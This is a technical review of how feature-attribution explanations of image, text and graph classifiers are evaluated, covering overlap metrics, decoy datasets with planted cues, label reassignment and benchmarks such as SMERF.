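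They also produced an extreme case of a model that doesn't rely on what people see. The image network VGG-16 classified 0.102% of the ImageNet validation images correctly with random, untrained weights. They then altered each image, too slightly for a person to notice, to push the network towards the correct label. The untrained network now scored 99.956%, compared with 72.230% for a trained VGG-16 on the original images. Grad-CAM highlighted the objects precisely for the trained network but not for the untrained one, so an overlap metric would give it a low score on the untrained network. But that network's correct answers depend on the hidden alterations, so an accurate map need not highlight the objects. The overlap score therefore doesn't show whether Grad-CAM's maps of the untrained network are accurate.

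### Moving the heatmap on chest X-rays

Medical imaging researchers disagree about whether to blame the explanation methods or the networks for problems with heatmaps. According to Baniecki and colleagues, Saporta and colleagues (2022) compared heatmaps with radiologists' markings on chest X-rays, found poor overlap, and concluded that clinicians cannot rely on the explanation methods. A second team compared heatmaps from networks with identical architectures and attributed the inconsistency to the networks.

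To show how much the score depends on the network, Baniecki and colleagues kept the explanation method fixed and changed the network. They trained an image network, DenseNet-121, to recognise lung conditions and made heatmaps with Grad-CAM. They then fine-tuned the network on X-rays for which radiologists had outlined each condition, with an extra term in the training loss:

$$L = L_{\text{classification}} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x} \big\lVert g(f,x) - M(x) \big\rVert^2$$

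Here $g(f,x)$ is the heatmap of network $f$ for X-ray $x$, rescaled from 0 to 1, and $M(x)$ is the radiologists' outline as a grid of ones and zeros. Minimising this loss keeps the classifications accurate while pulling the heatmap into the outline. They trained another version of the network with the outline inverted, which pushed the heatmap out of the original outline. The table gives results on separate X-rays for atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung) and enlarged cardiomediastinum (a widened central part of the chest).

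| Condition | Fine-tuning | AUC | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | None | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| | Towards the outline | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| | Away from the outline | 0.83 | 0.03 |
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum | None | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| | Towards the outline | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| | Away from the outline | 0.87 | 0.00 |

The explanation method, X-rays and outlines were the same throughout, and the network's accuracy on atelectasis barely changed. Yet Grad-CAM could get a fairly good score of 0.58 or a nearly useless one of 0.03. Baniecki and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks primarily evaluate the combination of a model and an explanation method, rather than the method alone.

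The extra term in the loss acts on the heatmap, though, and doesn't require the network to change the evidence it uses. Fine-tuning may have taught the network to rely on the outlined tissue, in which case Grad-CAM could have been faithful all along. Or the network may have kept relying on the same evidence while its heatmap moved, in which case at most one of the three very different maps can be accurate. Baniecki and colleagues acknowledge that training can change an explanation without any loss of performance, and cite earlier work by others that did this deliberately to fool interpretation methods. Similar AUCs therefore can't show which of the two happened. Finding out would require editing the X-rays, for example by covering the outlined area, and checking whether the three networks' outputs fall by different amounts.

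Wang and Wang show in a much simpler model that a heatmap can change while the decisions stay the same. They trained a linear classifier on handwritten digits and used each weight multiplied by its pixel value as the explanation. They then changed the weight of the top-left pixel so that it raised the scores of all ten digits equally. The digits' ranking did not change, so accuracy stayed at 79.51%. But the corner pixel now had the largest attribution in every image, and the pointing game score fell from 100% to 0%.

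Wang and Wang present this as a faithful explanation that the metric treats unfairly. They are right if the explanation is meant to account for the classifier's score for "7", since the corner pixel contributes to that score. Their claim is less clear if the explanation is meant to account for why the classifier chose "7" over "1", because the corner pixel has no influence on that choice. The example is good evidence that the pointing game is fragile, but it does not show a model choosing its answer because of a spurious cue.

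The X-ray results also depend on the combination of network and explanation method. In a larger experiment with three architectures and four other attribution methods, Baniecki and colleagues compared the mass accuracy of the versions tuned towards and away from the outlines. The largest difference was 0.174, for a vision transformer explained with SmoothGrad, although the two versions had almost identical average AUCs (0.724 and 0.723). For DenseNet, the difference was at most 0.06. The researchers trained each model from a single random seed, so some of the variation may be chance.

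### Planted patterns in graph networks

Graph neural networks classify whole graphs or the nodes in them. To test explanations of these networks, researchers often generate a random graph, attach a small pattern such as a five-node "house", and let the pattern determine the label. An explanation method scores well if it recovers the pattern. Because the researchers built the data, they know which part determines the label, and the first premise holds by construction. Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021), in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, argued that such comparisons can still be unfair. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) reports that they described several ways the network may not use the planted pattern.

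A network can treat one class as the default answer, for example. In *DT+GNN*, Müller, Martinkus and colleagues (2022) converted a graph network into small decision trees so that they could read its rules. The network decided whether a graph contained a house or a cycle, and it was right every time. Its final rule counted the nodes that belonged to a house and predicted "house" if there were five or more and "cycle" otherwise. The network had no rule for recognising a cycle, so an explanation that highlights the cycle would get a perfect overlap score for evidence the network doesn't use. This network is sound because the house is a true signal, so overlap can mislead even when a model isn't flawed.

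A network may also need only part of the pattern. Another benchmark attaches six-node cycles to a tree, and only the cycle nodes and the root have exactly two neighbours. Müller and colleagues' network identified a cycle node by checking whether its neighbours had two neighbours each. A faithful explanation for one node therefore leaves out some of the cycle, which lowers its score. Himmelhuber and colleagues found the same with house-shaped patterns, where either the triangle at the top or the square at the bottom was enough to predict one type of node correctly. They suggest searching for the smallest pattern that a particular network needs and using that as the reference.

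Some benchmarks can be solved without any knowledge of the model being explained. Chaszczewicz reports a later comparison on the original synthetic datasets, in which simple baselines almost always beat the specialised explanation methods. One of these baselines was PageRank, which ranks nodes by their position in the graph.

Even the first premise can fail with real molecules. Several papers treated a nitro group (one nitrogen and two oxygen atoms) as the correct explanation for why a molecule causes mutations. Müller and colleagues point out that every molecule in MUTAG, a popular dataset, contains this group, so its presence cannot separate the two classes. Classifying the molecules by how many bonds their atoms have gave 89% accuracy. Müller and colleagues suspect that the names were mixed up, because several papers use the name MUTAG for a different dataset, Mutagenicity.

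Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks*, state the general objection. Several rationales can lead to the correct label, and a trained network may have learned one of them or something else entirely. Scoring an explanation against a rationale that the network does not use is simply incorrect. Their own accuracy metric computes the Jaccard index against every rationale the researchers accept and keeps the best match:

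$$\text{accuracy} = \max_{M \in \mathcal{M}} \frac{TP}{TP + FP + FN}$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of accepted rationales, $TP$ counts the elements in both the explanation and the rationale, $FP$ those only in the explanation, and $FN$ those only in the rationale. Accepting several rationales helps when the network has learned an alternative that the researchers thought of, but not when it relies on none of the accepted rationales. Agarwal and colleagues therefore measure faithfulness separately, by comparing the network's predictions on the full input with its predictions on the highlighted features alone. Across their synthetic datasets, the explanation method SubgraphX was best on average on both measures. Grad-CAM came second for overlap, and the plain gradient came second for faithfulness.

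*Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment* (2023) trains one graph network on data where the planted pattern is unrelated to the type of base graph, and another on data where the two are correlated. A successful explanation should expose the second network's bias. PGExplainer, a well-known explanation method, gave similar explanations for both networks, and these still matched the planted patterns closely. An overlap metric would therefore have scored it highly even though it missed the bias. *Probing GNN Explainers* (2021) similarly holds that if a network is biased against a protected group, its explanation should reflect that bias.

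### Words that people highlight

Benchmarks for text classifiers compare explanations with human rationales, the words that annotators highlighted to justify a label. This comparison can also penalize a faithful explanation when the model relies on other words. Suppose a hate-speech classifier flags a post because it contains a particular hashtag, but the annotators highlighted an insult elsewhere in the post. A faithful explanation marks only the hashtag, so it gets a token-F1 of zero.

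Annotators also disagree with each other. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies two hate-speech datasets, HateXplain (20,000 English posts) and HateBRXplain (7,000 Portuguese comments). Agreement on which words to highlight was 0.49 in English and 0.62 in Portuguese, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Researchers usually keep only the words that a majority chose, which hides this disagreement and produces a single "correct" answer that some annotators did not share.

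Muscato and colleagues use token-F1, IoU-F1 and the area under the precision–recall curve, but call them measures of plausibility and report faithfulness separately. Two of their faithfulness measures are comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the classifier's confidence when the words in the explanation are removed, and sufficiency is the drop when only those words remain. A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. The table compares two ways of training BERT, a small language model, on the English posts. Masked rationale prediction first trains the model to predict which words people highlighted, then trains it to classify. Supervised rational attention trains it to classify while pulling its attention weights towards the words people highlighted. Both methods use the attention weights as the explanation.

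| Training | IoU-F1 | Token-F1 | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked rationale prediction | 0.141 | 0.504 | 0.479 | 0.067 |
| Supervised rational attention | 0.539 | 0.651 | 0.417 | −0.013 |

Supervised attention scores nearly four times as high on IoU-F1, which measures agreement with people, but its comprehensiveness is slightly worse and its sufficiency slightly better. Treating IoU-F1 as a measure of faithfulness would therefore suggest a large advantage that neither faithfulness measure clearly supports. But on the Portuguese comments, supervised attention was best on all four measures, so plausibility and faithfulness can also improve together.

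The high overlap is not very surprising, because training pulled the attention weights towards the words humans had chosen. Baniecki and colleagues trained their X-ray heatmaps in much the same way. In both cases, a high score confirms that the training worked on the explanation, but showing that the model relies on the highlighted evidence requires a separate test.

### When overlap is a fair test

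Overlap can be a good test of the model if there is independent reason to trust the explanation method. Bang and colleagues use it this way. They added a small coloured square to the corner of images of handwritten digits and trained two networks. In one network's training images, the colour matched the digit (red for 0, orange for 1 and so on), and in the other's it was random. They then compared gradient heatmaps from both networks with the digit on images with matching colours, and with the square on images with random colours.

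| | Trained on random colours | Trained on matching colours |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, matching colours | 0.981 | 0.996 |
| Accuracy, random colours | 0.981 | 0.461 |
| Brightest pixel on the digit, matching colours | 0.699 | 0.048 |
| Brightest pixel on the square, random colours | 0.000 | 0.937 |
| IoU with the digit, matching colours | 0.294 | 0.087 |

The pointing game clearly separates the two networks, even though the flawed one has higher accuracy on images with matching colours. The drop to 0.461 confirms that the heatmaps were right about the flawed network. An evaluator needs only the digit's outline for this test and doesn't have to guess the cue in advance. The absolute scores are much less informative, since even the sound network's IoU of 0.294 is well below the common pass mark of 0.5.

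A less reliable explanation method could have made the sound network look flawed too. In the cat-and-dog experiment described earlier, the heatmaps highlighted the watermark even for networks that had not learned to treat it as a sign of "dog". The range of scores also depends on the method. When Bang and colleagues scored a large set of ImageNet classifiers, the average IoU ranged from 0 to 0.2 with plain gradients and from 0.1 to 0.6 with Grad-CAM. They advise comparing models only with the same method, and note that gradient maps of transformers are blocky, which makes transformers' scores hard to compare with those of other architectures.

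A low score can also mean that the expected region was too narrow. Bang and colleagues trained three copies of a network to detect smiles, using photographs in which hair colour did not predict smiling. All three were 92–93% accurate. The brightest pixel fell on the mouth in 84% of images for one copy, 39% for another and 0.2% for the third, which focused more on the nose. By this measure, the third copy looks as bad as a network they had trained to rely on hair colour, which scored 0%. But smiling changes the rest of the face too, so the third copy may still be using valid evidence. A high score can also mislead, if the spurious cue lies inside the expected region. A network that recognises apples only because they are red will have a heatmap centred on the apple.

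Overlap is a fair test of the explanation method if the evaluator knows what the model relies on. The evaluator can keep the same formulas and change only the reference region. In the corner-patch example, using the patch as the reference gives the faithful map a mass accuracy of 0.90 and the false one 0.10. According to Akhavan Rahnama, only references taken from interpretable models, such as linear ones, avoid the blame problem, though he finds other limitations in them. For graph networks, *GInX-Eval* tests the second premise by checking whether the supposed ground truth is informative to the network.

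A model's own explanation may not be faithful. *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* reports that graph networks designed to explain themselves can classify as well as possible while giving explanations unrelated to how they infer the labels.

Finally, some users want a location and don't mind how the system found it. If a hospital wants software to mark the collapsed part of a lung so that a radiologist can check it quickly, IoU with the radiologists' outlines is the right measure. For that purpose, the false map in the corner-patch example is the better one. The obvious alternative to explanation maps is then a network trained to outline the condition directly, and Baniecki and colleagues cite a study by Arun and colleagues that compared the two on chest X-rays. But the hospital could not use that IoU score as evidence that its classifier relies on the lung.

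## Planting a cue and proving that the model uses it

To find out what a model relies on, experimenters can add a spurious cue to its training data, such as a grey square whose shade depends on the image's label. This is called a planted cue, and a dataset built around one is called a decoy dataset. The evaluator can then use the square as the reference region for explanations. But the model might rely on the square, the object in the image or both, so the evaluator also has to show which it uses.

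### Decoy MNIST

MNIST is a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) put a 4 by 4 pixel grey swatch in a randomly chosen corner of each image. In the training images, the swatch had the shade $255 - 25y$ for the digit $y$, so the swatch was shade 180 for a 3 and shade 80 for a 7. In the test images, the shades were random.

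The small network scored 98% on ordinary training images and 96% on ordinary test images. On the decoy version, it scored 99.6% on training images and 55% on test images. The drop to 55% is good evidence that the network relied on the swatch, since the test digits were as legible as before. It must also have used the digit, because a network that used only the swatch would be right about 10% of the time when the shades are random.

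Both plain gradients and LIME revealed the swatch. In one test image, the network classified a 7 as a 3, and both explanations highlighted the corner.

Ross and colleagues also made a tabular decoy dataset by attaching four measurements of iris flowers to records of breast tumours. The network's average accuracy fell from 92% to 81% when they removed the flower measurements from the test data, so the network was using them. The gradients gave these measurements large scores, but LIME picked out only one important feature, which came from the tumour data. Without the accuracy test, LIME's explanation would have looked more sensible than the gradients.

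The main purpose of both datasets was to test a way of repairing flawed models. Ross and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss:

$$L = L_{\text{classification}} + \lambda \sum_{n,d} \left( A_{nd}\, \frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}} \sum_k \log \hat y_{nk} \right)^2$$

Here $\hat y_{nk}$ is the network's probability of class $k$ for image $n$, and $A_{nd}$ is 1 if pixel $d$ of that image belongs to the swatch and 0 otherwise. The penalty grows when small changes to the swatch would change the network's probabilities. The full loss also has a standard term that keeps the parameters small. With the penalty, accuracy on the random-shade test images rose to the level of a network trained on ordinary MNIST. This gain shows that the network changed the evidence it used, because accuracy on those images doesn't depend on any explanation. Baniecki and colleagues also trained networks through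 their heatmaps, but their results could not show whether the networks had made such a change.

### Decoy datasets in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use Decoy MNIST mainly to compare repairs. In *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025) argue that penalising the gradient at a single image is unreliable, because a tiny change to the image can alter the gradient drastically. Their loss keeps the gradient small over a range of changes to the irrelevant pixels. They tested it on Decoy MNIST and on two datasets modelled on it, Decoy DERM (skin images) and Decoy IMDB (film reviews). The table gives accuracy on the group of test examples that the classifier got wrong most often.

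| Training | Decoy MNIST | Decoy DERM | Decoy IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.4% | 48.4% | 0.1% |
| The 2017 gradient penalty | 85.4% | 68.3% | 64.7% |
| Best version of the new loss | 94.7% | 78.1% | 83.0% |

On the film reviews, ordinary training gave an average accuracy of 50.0% and a worst-group accuracy of almost zero. These are about the scores to expect from a classifier that uses only the planted cue.

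Scores on "Decoy MNIST" are often not comparable between papers, because the name covers several datasets. *Regularizing Explanations in Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) puts a swatch in all four corners, which lowers accuracy from 98.7% to 72.5%. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) places a coloured decoy beside the digit and randomly swaps their positions. Other papers plant different cues in the same digits. *Prospective Prediction of OOD Degradation from Source-Side Training Dynamics* (2026) uses a single coloured pixel, and *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (2026) puts a watermark on every training image of a 6. *Overcoming Shortcut Learning in Graph Neural Networks through Active Explanation Guidance* (2026) uses two coloured corner patches in images converted to graphs.

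In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) tested whether fixing a model's explanations also fixes the model. They pasted small pictures of clothing onto photographic backgrounds and planted one of three cues: a coloured square in the corner, a type of background, or a colour cast over the whole image. They measured reliance on the cue in two ways. First, they compared accuracy on test images where the cue still matched the label with accuracy on images where the cue was random. Second, they showed the network the garment alone and the cue alone, and took the difference in accuracy. With the corner square, the network was more accurate on the cue alone than on the garment alone, even when the square matched the label in only half of the training images.

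They then tried several repairs. Some targeted the explanation, by penalising attribution outside the garment or pulling the heatmap towards the garment. These raised the share of attribution on the garment by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy with random cues by at most 1.6 points. Training the network on extra images that showed only the garment raised that accuracy by up to 4.8 points but improved the heatmaps less. An evaluator who looked only at the heatmaps would therefore have preferred the repairs with the smaller gains in accuracy.

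In one case, combining all the repairs made the network rely less on the corner square and shifted its heatmaps strongly towards the garment. Yet the new heatmaps scored lower than the old ones on a faithfulness test, which changes the highlighted pixels and records the effect on the output. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that the training changed the explanations more than it changed the network's behaviour. They also point out that the unrepaired network's heatmaps can be highly faithful, because they show the square it relies on.

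### Objects pasted into scenes

In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) built a dataset in which every image has two correct labels. They cut out objects from ten classes, such as dogs and backpacks, and pasted them into scenes from ten classes, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Each pairing of object class and scene class has 1,000 images. They trained two networks on these images, one to name the object and the other to name the scene.

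| | Object in scene | Object on grey | Scene without object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the object network | 91.1% | 93.1% | 9.7% |
| Accuracy of the scene network | 94.0% | 9.8% | 95.5% |

Because objects and scenes are paired evenly, knowing that an image shows a bedroom gives no information about the object in it, so the object network could not have reached 91.1% accuracy without using the object. The scene network does not lose accuracy when the object is removed. A faithful method should therefore give the object's pixels much higher scores for the object network than for the scene network.

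Yang and Kim measure this with a model contrast score. If $G(f)$ is the average attribution of the object's pixels for network $f$, over images it classifies correctly, then

$$\text{contrast} = G(f_{\text{object}}) - G(f_{\text{scene}})$$

Any method that draws the same map for both networks has a contrast of zero, including a useless one that gives every pixel zero attribution. That all-zero method would do perfectly on a simpler test that measured only whether attribution on the object was low in explanations of the scene network.

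Concept scores had the highest contrast, closely followed by Grad-CAM. Guided backpropagation did poorly because the object's edges stayed visible in its maps whatever the network relied on. Plain gradients also had low contrast, but did well in two tests of a single network. In one, Yang and Kim compared the attribution of the pasted object with that of the scenery it had covered. The scenery mattered more to the scene network, and Grad-CAM and plain gradients most often ranked the two correctly. In the other, they adjusted a picture of a dog until adding it to a scene barely changed the network's output. Most of the other methods still gave the dog's area much higher attribution in over 80% of images.

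They also made the dog a partial cue by training ten more scene networks, with dogs in every image of one scene class for the first network, two for the second, and so on up to all ten. When only the bamboo forests had dogs, removing the dog lowered accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78%. When every class had dogs, removing it lowered accuracy only from 95% to 93%. Concept scores and Grad-CAM followed this trend, while the other methods changed much less. Even the network for which the dog was most useful recognised most bamboo forests without one, so it relied on both the dog and the scene.

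### Changing the labels of reviews

In *Data Staining*, Sippy, Bansal and Weld (2020) change the labels and leave the inputs alone. In their illustration, every product review that mentions cotton candy gets a positive label. A classifier trained on these labels should call "This cotton candy ruined my day" positive, and a faithful explanation should name the words "cotton candy".

In the experiments, they picked two words at random and found all the training reviews that contained both. They gave all of these reviews whichever label was rarer among them, then trained a classifier. They continued only if the classifier agreed with this rule on at least 90% of the held-out reviews that contained both words, and the average agreement was 95%. They then took test reviews whose label the rule had reversed and counted how many of the two words appeared among each explanation's top few words.

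On most of the opaque classifiers, such as neural networks and random forests, the simplest method worked best. It removes words and measures which removals change the output most. It usually beat LIME and SHAP, though it did worse than them on decision trees. Sippy and colleagues were surprised, because the method doesn't account for interactions between words and their rule applies only when both words are present. A likely reason for its success is that removing either word breaks the rule. They acknowledge that their choice of rules may favor this method.

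Agreement with the planted rule is imperfect evidence that an explanation is faithful, because the classifier may have learned a different rule that makes the same predictions. If "cotton" never appears without "candy", a classifier that looks only for "candy" makes the same predictions as one that looks for both. An explanation that names only "candy" would then be faithful but lose half its marks. Sippy and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that it should affect all explanation methods equally when averaged over many randomly chosen rules. They therefore recommend using the scores only to compare methods, which seems right, since averaging doesn't reveal what any particular classifier used.

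### Birds in the sky and dogs in bamboo

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, planted a background cue by placing every bird against the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest, then trained a network to tell birds from dogs. When they tested it on skies and bamboo forests with no animals in them, it chose the animal that matched the background 97% of the time, so it had learned to use the background.

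They compared the maps from 15 attribution methods with two reference masks. The strict mask puts all the importance on the background and none on the animal. The relaxed mask weights the strict one by the attribution map of the same background without an animal. The table shows how similar the maps from some of the methods are to each mask, on a scale where 1 means identical. VarGrad measures how much the gradient varies when noise is added to the image.

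| Method | Strict mask | Relaxed mask |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| LIME | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| SHAP | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| VarGrad | 0.075 | 0.98 |

Similarity to the relaxed mask ranged from 0.78 to 0.98 across the 15 methods, while random maps scored practically zero. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods can identify a spurious background, although the 54 participants in their study did not convincingly reject the flawed model.

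The reference is much fairer than an outline of the animal would be, because it rewards a method for exposing the background. But the relaxed mask itself contains an attribution map, so a method can score well by giving similar maps with and without the animal, whether or not either map is accurate. VarGrad has the highest score on the relaxed mask and one of the two lowest on the strict one. Guided backpropagation scores about as well as the plain gradient, although its maps hardly changed in Yang and Kim's experiment when the network's evidence changed. High similarity is therefore weak evidence that a method responds to what the network uses.

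### Why accuracy on the background was not enough

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, raise a more basic objection to the masks. They trained a network on the birds-and-dogs data, and it was highly accurate on the background alone, on the animal alone, and on both together. The strict mask is right only if the network ignores the animal when both are present, but the network's accuracy on backgrounds shows only that the background is enough for a correct answer. A method that gave the dog some importance would therefore score lower, even though it might be correct.

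The planted background and the animal were both perfectly correlated with the label, so the training data cannot determine which one a network will use. Ross and colleagues built the same ambiguity into a set of tiny coloured images, where one class satisfied two rules (the four corners match, and three pixels at the top all differ) and the other class satisfied neither. Gradients and LIME both highlighted the corners. Ross and colleagues took this as evidence both that the network had learned the corner rule and that the two methods work. But the highlighted corners can't be an independent test of the methods if they are also the evidence for what the network learned.

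Zhou and colleagues raise another problem with cutting an image into animal and background. If a dog is cut out of a forest scene, the hole still shows the dog's shape. A heatmap that highlights the whole background and stops exactly at the dog's edge may therefore mean that the network is using either the background or the dog's outline. They make the same objection to Yang and Kim's cut-outs. They also point out that objects on plain grey were unlike anything in the training data, so a network could fail on them because they are unfamiliar.

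Of Yang and Kim's two experiments, the series with dogs in some scene classes is more open to these objections. Both the dog and the scenery predict the label, so a network could have relied on the scenery alone. The comparison of the object and scene networks is safer because the object and the scenery are independent of each other.

### Label reassignment

Zhou and colleagues solve the problem by making the original evidence unreliable. For two classes, the procedure is as follows:

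1. Take photographs of two similar bird species, labelled by species.
2. Keep each photograph's label with probability $r$, and flip it otherwise.
3. Add the cue, such as a watermark, to the photographs whose new label is positive. Leave the others unchanged.
4. Train a network on the new labels, and test it on held-back photographs that have gone through the same steps.

Apart from the cue, a photograph can reveal at most which species it shows. The species matches the new label with probability $r$, so a network that recognises every bird perfectly but ignores the cue will be right with probability $r$ if it answers with the species' old label, or $1-r$ if it answers with the opposite. Its best possible expected accuracy is therefore

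$$p^* = \max(r,\, 1-r)$$

If $r = 0.8$, a network that ignores the cue has an expected accuracy of at most 80%, so a reliable 95% proves that the network uses the cue. If $r = 0.3$, the limit is 70%, because most labels have flipped and the opposite answer is the better guess. If $r = 1$, as in the birds-and-dogs experiment, the limit is 100%, so no accuracy can prove that the network uses the cue.

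At $r = 0.5$, the new labels are coin flips and the bird gives no information about them. Zhou and colleagues had 100 test photographs of each species, which makes 200 for a pair. A network that ignores the watermark should get about 100 of them right, but it could be lucky. The probability that it gets 120 or more right, an accuracy of at least 60%, is

$$\sum_{n=120}^{200} \binom{200}{n}\, 0.5^{200} \approx 0.0028$$

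or about 1 in 350. This is convincing for a single network. Among 100 networks that all ignored the cue, though, there would be about a one in four chance that at least one reached 60%. Zhou and colleagues avoid this problem by analysing only networks with an accuracy above 95%. The probability of getting at least 190 of 200 right by luck is below $10^{-43}$.

A network that exceeds the limit must use the cue, but it may also use other features. If its accuracy is 60% at $r = 0.5$, something other than the watermark decides many of its answers. If its accuracy is 95% or more, other features can cause very few wrong answers, so Zhou and colleagues expect nearly all the attribution to fall on the cue. This expectation may be slightly too strict. Other features could still change the network's score without changing its answer, as the corner pixel did in Wang and Wang's digit classifier, and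 an attribution method that explains the score should include them.

Label flipping is also useful for checking a repair. *From Objectives to What Models Learn* (2026) plants a bright marker in the corner of MNIST images and flips 25% of the labels, which limits a network that uses only the digit to about 75% accuracy. As training discourages reliance on the marker more strongly, accuracy falls towards that level, which is a sign that the repair is working.

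### Where the cue could have appeared

A network can treat a missing watermark as evidence for "negative", just as a pneumonia detector can treat a missing hospital tag as evidence for "healthy". A correct explanation would then point to where the watermark would have been, but an evaluator whose reference region covers only visible watermarks would count it as wrong.

Zhou and colleagues give an example in which positive images have a watermark along the top edge and negative images have one along the bottom. A network might use only the top edge and classify an image as negative whenever that edge has no watermark. For a negative image, a faithful map would then highlight the top edge, but a reference region based on that image's own watermark would include only the bottom edge.

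They therefore use the same region for every image, a joint effective region that includes every place any version of the cue could have changed. If the watermark's position is random within a rectangle, the region includes the whole rectangle. The metric is the mass accuracy for this region, except that negative scores count by their absolute value instead of as zero.

Everything that distinguishes positive from negative photographs at $r = 0.5$ is inside this region, so the dog-outline problem cannot arise. But the region can be large, so the score is informative only when compared with the score of an evenly spread map.

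### How attribution methods scored

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks at $r = 0.5$, each on a random pair of similar bird species with one of five cues: a blurred border, a dimmed centre, a stripe of shifted colour, a stripe of noisy pixels, or a watermark. About 70 of the networks passed the 95% threshold. The researchers then tested plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP.

No method consistently put close to 100% of its attribution inside the region. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% in regions that covered 40% of the image. An evenly spread map would get 40%. SHAP's performance depended strongly on the type of cue. The methods also tended to detect a watermark better when it was present than when its absence was the evidence, so their maps for negative photographs were often more misleading.

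An unfair reference cannot explain these scores, because every network in the comparison was deliberately flawed and the explanation methods received full credit for exposing the flaw. The methods still missed much of what the networks used.

Two further tests gave similar results. As a network's accuracy rises during training, it must be relying more on the cue, so the attribution inside the region should rise too. This happened consistently only for SHAP with watermarks. Zhou and colleagues also varied how visible each cue was, for example by changing the watermark's font size. SHAP found large watermarks more easily than small ones, and no method reliably found faint cues, which people are most likely to overlook.

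They then raised $r$ above 0.5, so that the bird became useful again. There is no longer a single correct division of credit, but Shapley values computed from accuracy set a minimum for the cue's share. For a perfect network at $r = 0.8$, the cue alone gives 100% accuracy, the bird alone at most 80%, and guessing 50%. Averaged over the two orders in which they can be added, the cue contributes at least $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.5 + 0.2) = 0.35$ of the 0.5 improvement over guessing, or 70% of the credit. In general, the cue's share should be at least $1.5 - r$. For watermarks, SHAP's attribution fell as $r$ rose, as it should. For the other cues, even SHAP, which is meant to approximate Shapley values, did not show this trend.

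### Attention and rationales in beer reviews

In an experiment on text, Zhou and colleagues randomly labeled beer reviews as positive or negative, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in the positive reviews and to "a" in the negative ones. Nothing else in a review predicted its label, and the network was more than 97% accurate, so it had to be using these articles. The articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention, or 10.3% on average over 11 training runs. Anyone who read the attention weights as an explanation would have had almost no chance of noticing that the articles decided the answer.

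The network's design may partly explain this. It first combines information from neighbouring words, so attention to "beer" can carry information about the word "the" before it. That would explain how the network can work well with such weights, but it doesn't make them any more useful to someone looking for the cue.

A harder version included words that resemble the cue but carry no information. The articles in one half of each review matched the label, while those in the other half were all "a" or all "the" at random. When the informative articles were in the first half, the first network put all its attention on them, but ten more training runs did not reproduce this result. The informative articles received 15.9% of the attention on average, with a standard deviation of 25.7 points. When the informative articles were in the second half, they received 12.0% and the uninformative ones 12.6%.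 The attention on the uninformative articles is a false alarm, because the network could hardly have been so accurate if those articles had influenced its answers much.

Rationale models did considerably better. These have one component that selects words from the review and another that classifies the review using only those words. In the simpler experiment, nearly all selected the articles almost perfectly. The exception tended to pick the first few words of each review, which still included some articles. In the harder version, the selected words were almost all articles, but some models chose uninformative ones and missed informative ones, so a reader would learn that articles mattered but could be wrong about which ones.

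Zhou and colleagues recommend testing an explanation method before using it on a real model, by training a model that is guaranteed to use a known cue and checking that the method highlights it. Yang and Kim similarly defend artificial tests, arguing that a method that fails an easy test will probably fail harder ones. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, especially if the planted cue is more conspicuous than the cues that might be hidden in the real data. For example, a large watermark would have made SHAP look more dependable than it was with small ones.

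## Models that use several features, and tests that remove them

The networks that Zhou and colleagues explained relied almost entirely on a planted cue, because reassigning the labels had made the rest of each photograph useless for predicting them. Models that learn a shortcut from ordinary data often rely on a mixture of the shortcut and other features. Lapuschkin and colleagues' horse classifier, for example, could use the source tag only on pictures that had one. To score explanations of such a model, an evaluator needs to know which features the model relied on in each picture.

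### Letters and boxes

Kim and colleagues point out that earlier controlled tests covered only models that rely on a single region of the image. Their benchmark, SMERF, adds models that combine several regions. Each image is a black square of 64 by 64 pixels with up to three white objects in random positions: a letter (A or B), a large box and a small box. The letter is the true signal and the boxes are spurious cues. The letter can be A, B or missing, and each box can be present or missing, which gives 12 combinations, or "buckets". By choosing a label for each bucket, the researchers set the rule that a network has to learn. There are three settings:

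- No reliance on the spurious cues. The label is 0 for an A and 1 for a B, whatever boxes are present.
- Full reliance. The label depends only on the boxes. Under one rule it is 1 whenever the large box is present, and under another only when both boxes are.
- Conditional reliance. The letter decides in some images and the boxes in others. Under one rule, an image with a small box gets a 1 if it also has a large box and a 0 if it doesn't, while the letter decides any image without a small box.

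A single object decides the label in two of the seven rules, and several objects do in the other five. To verify that a network has learned its rule, the researchers test whether it is almost perfectly accurate on new images from every bucket. They can also generate images that differ in only one object and check that the network's output changes exactly when the correct label does.

Their main metric is mass accuracy, with the objects that decided the label as the reference region. A method succeeds in a bucket if it scores above 0.5. When a single object decided the label, most of the ten methods succeeded on average, but plain gradients, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation did not. Even the better methods scored lower when irrelevant objects appeared in the image, because they gave those objects some of the attribution. Only one variant of DeepLIFT, which compares a network's activity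 on the input with its activity on a baseline, succeeded in every bucket for both single-object rules.

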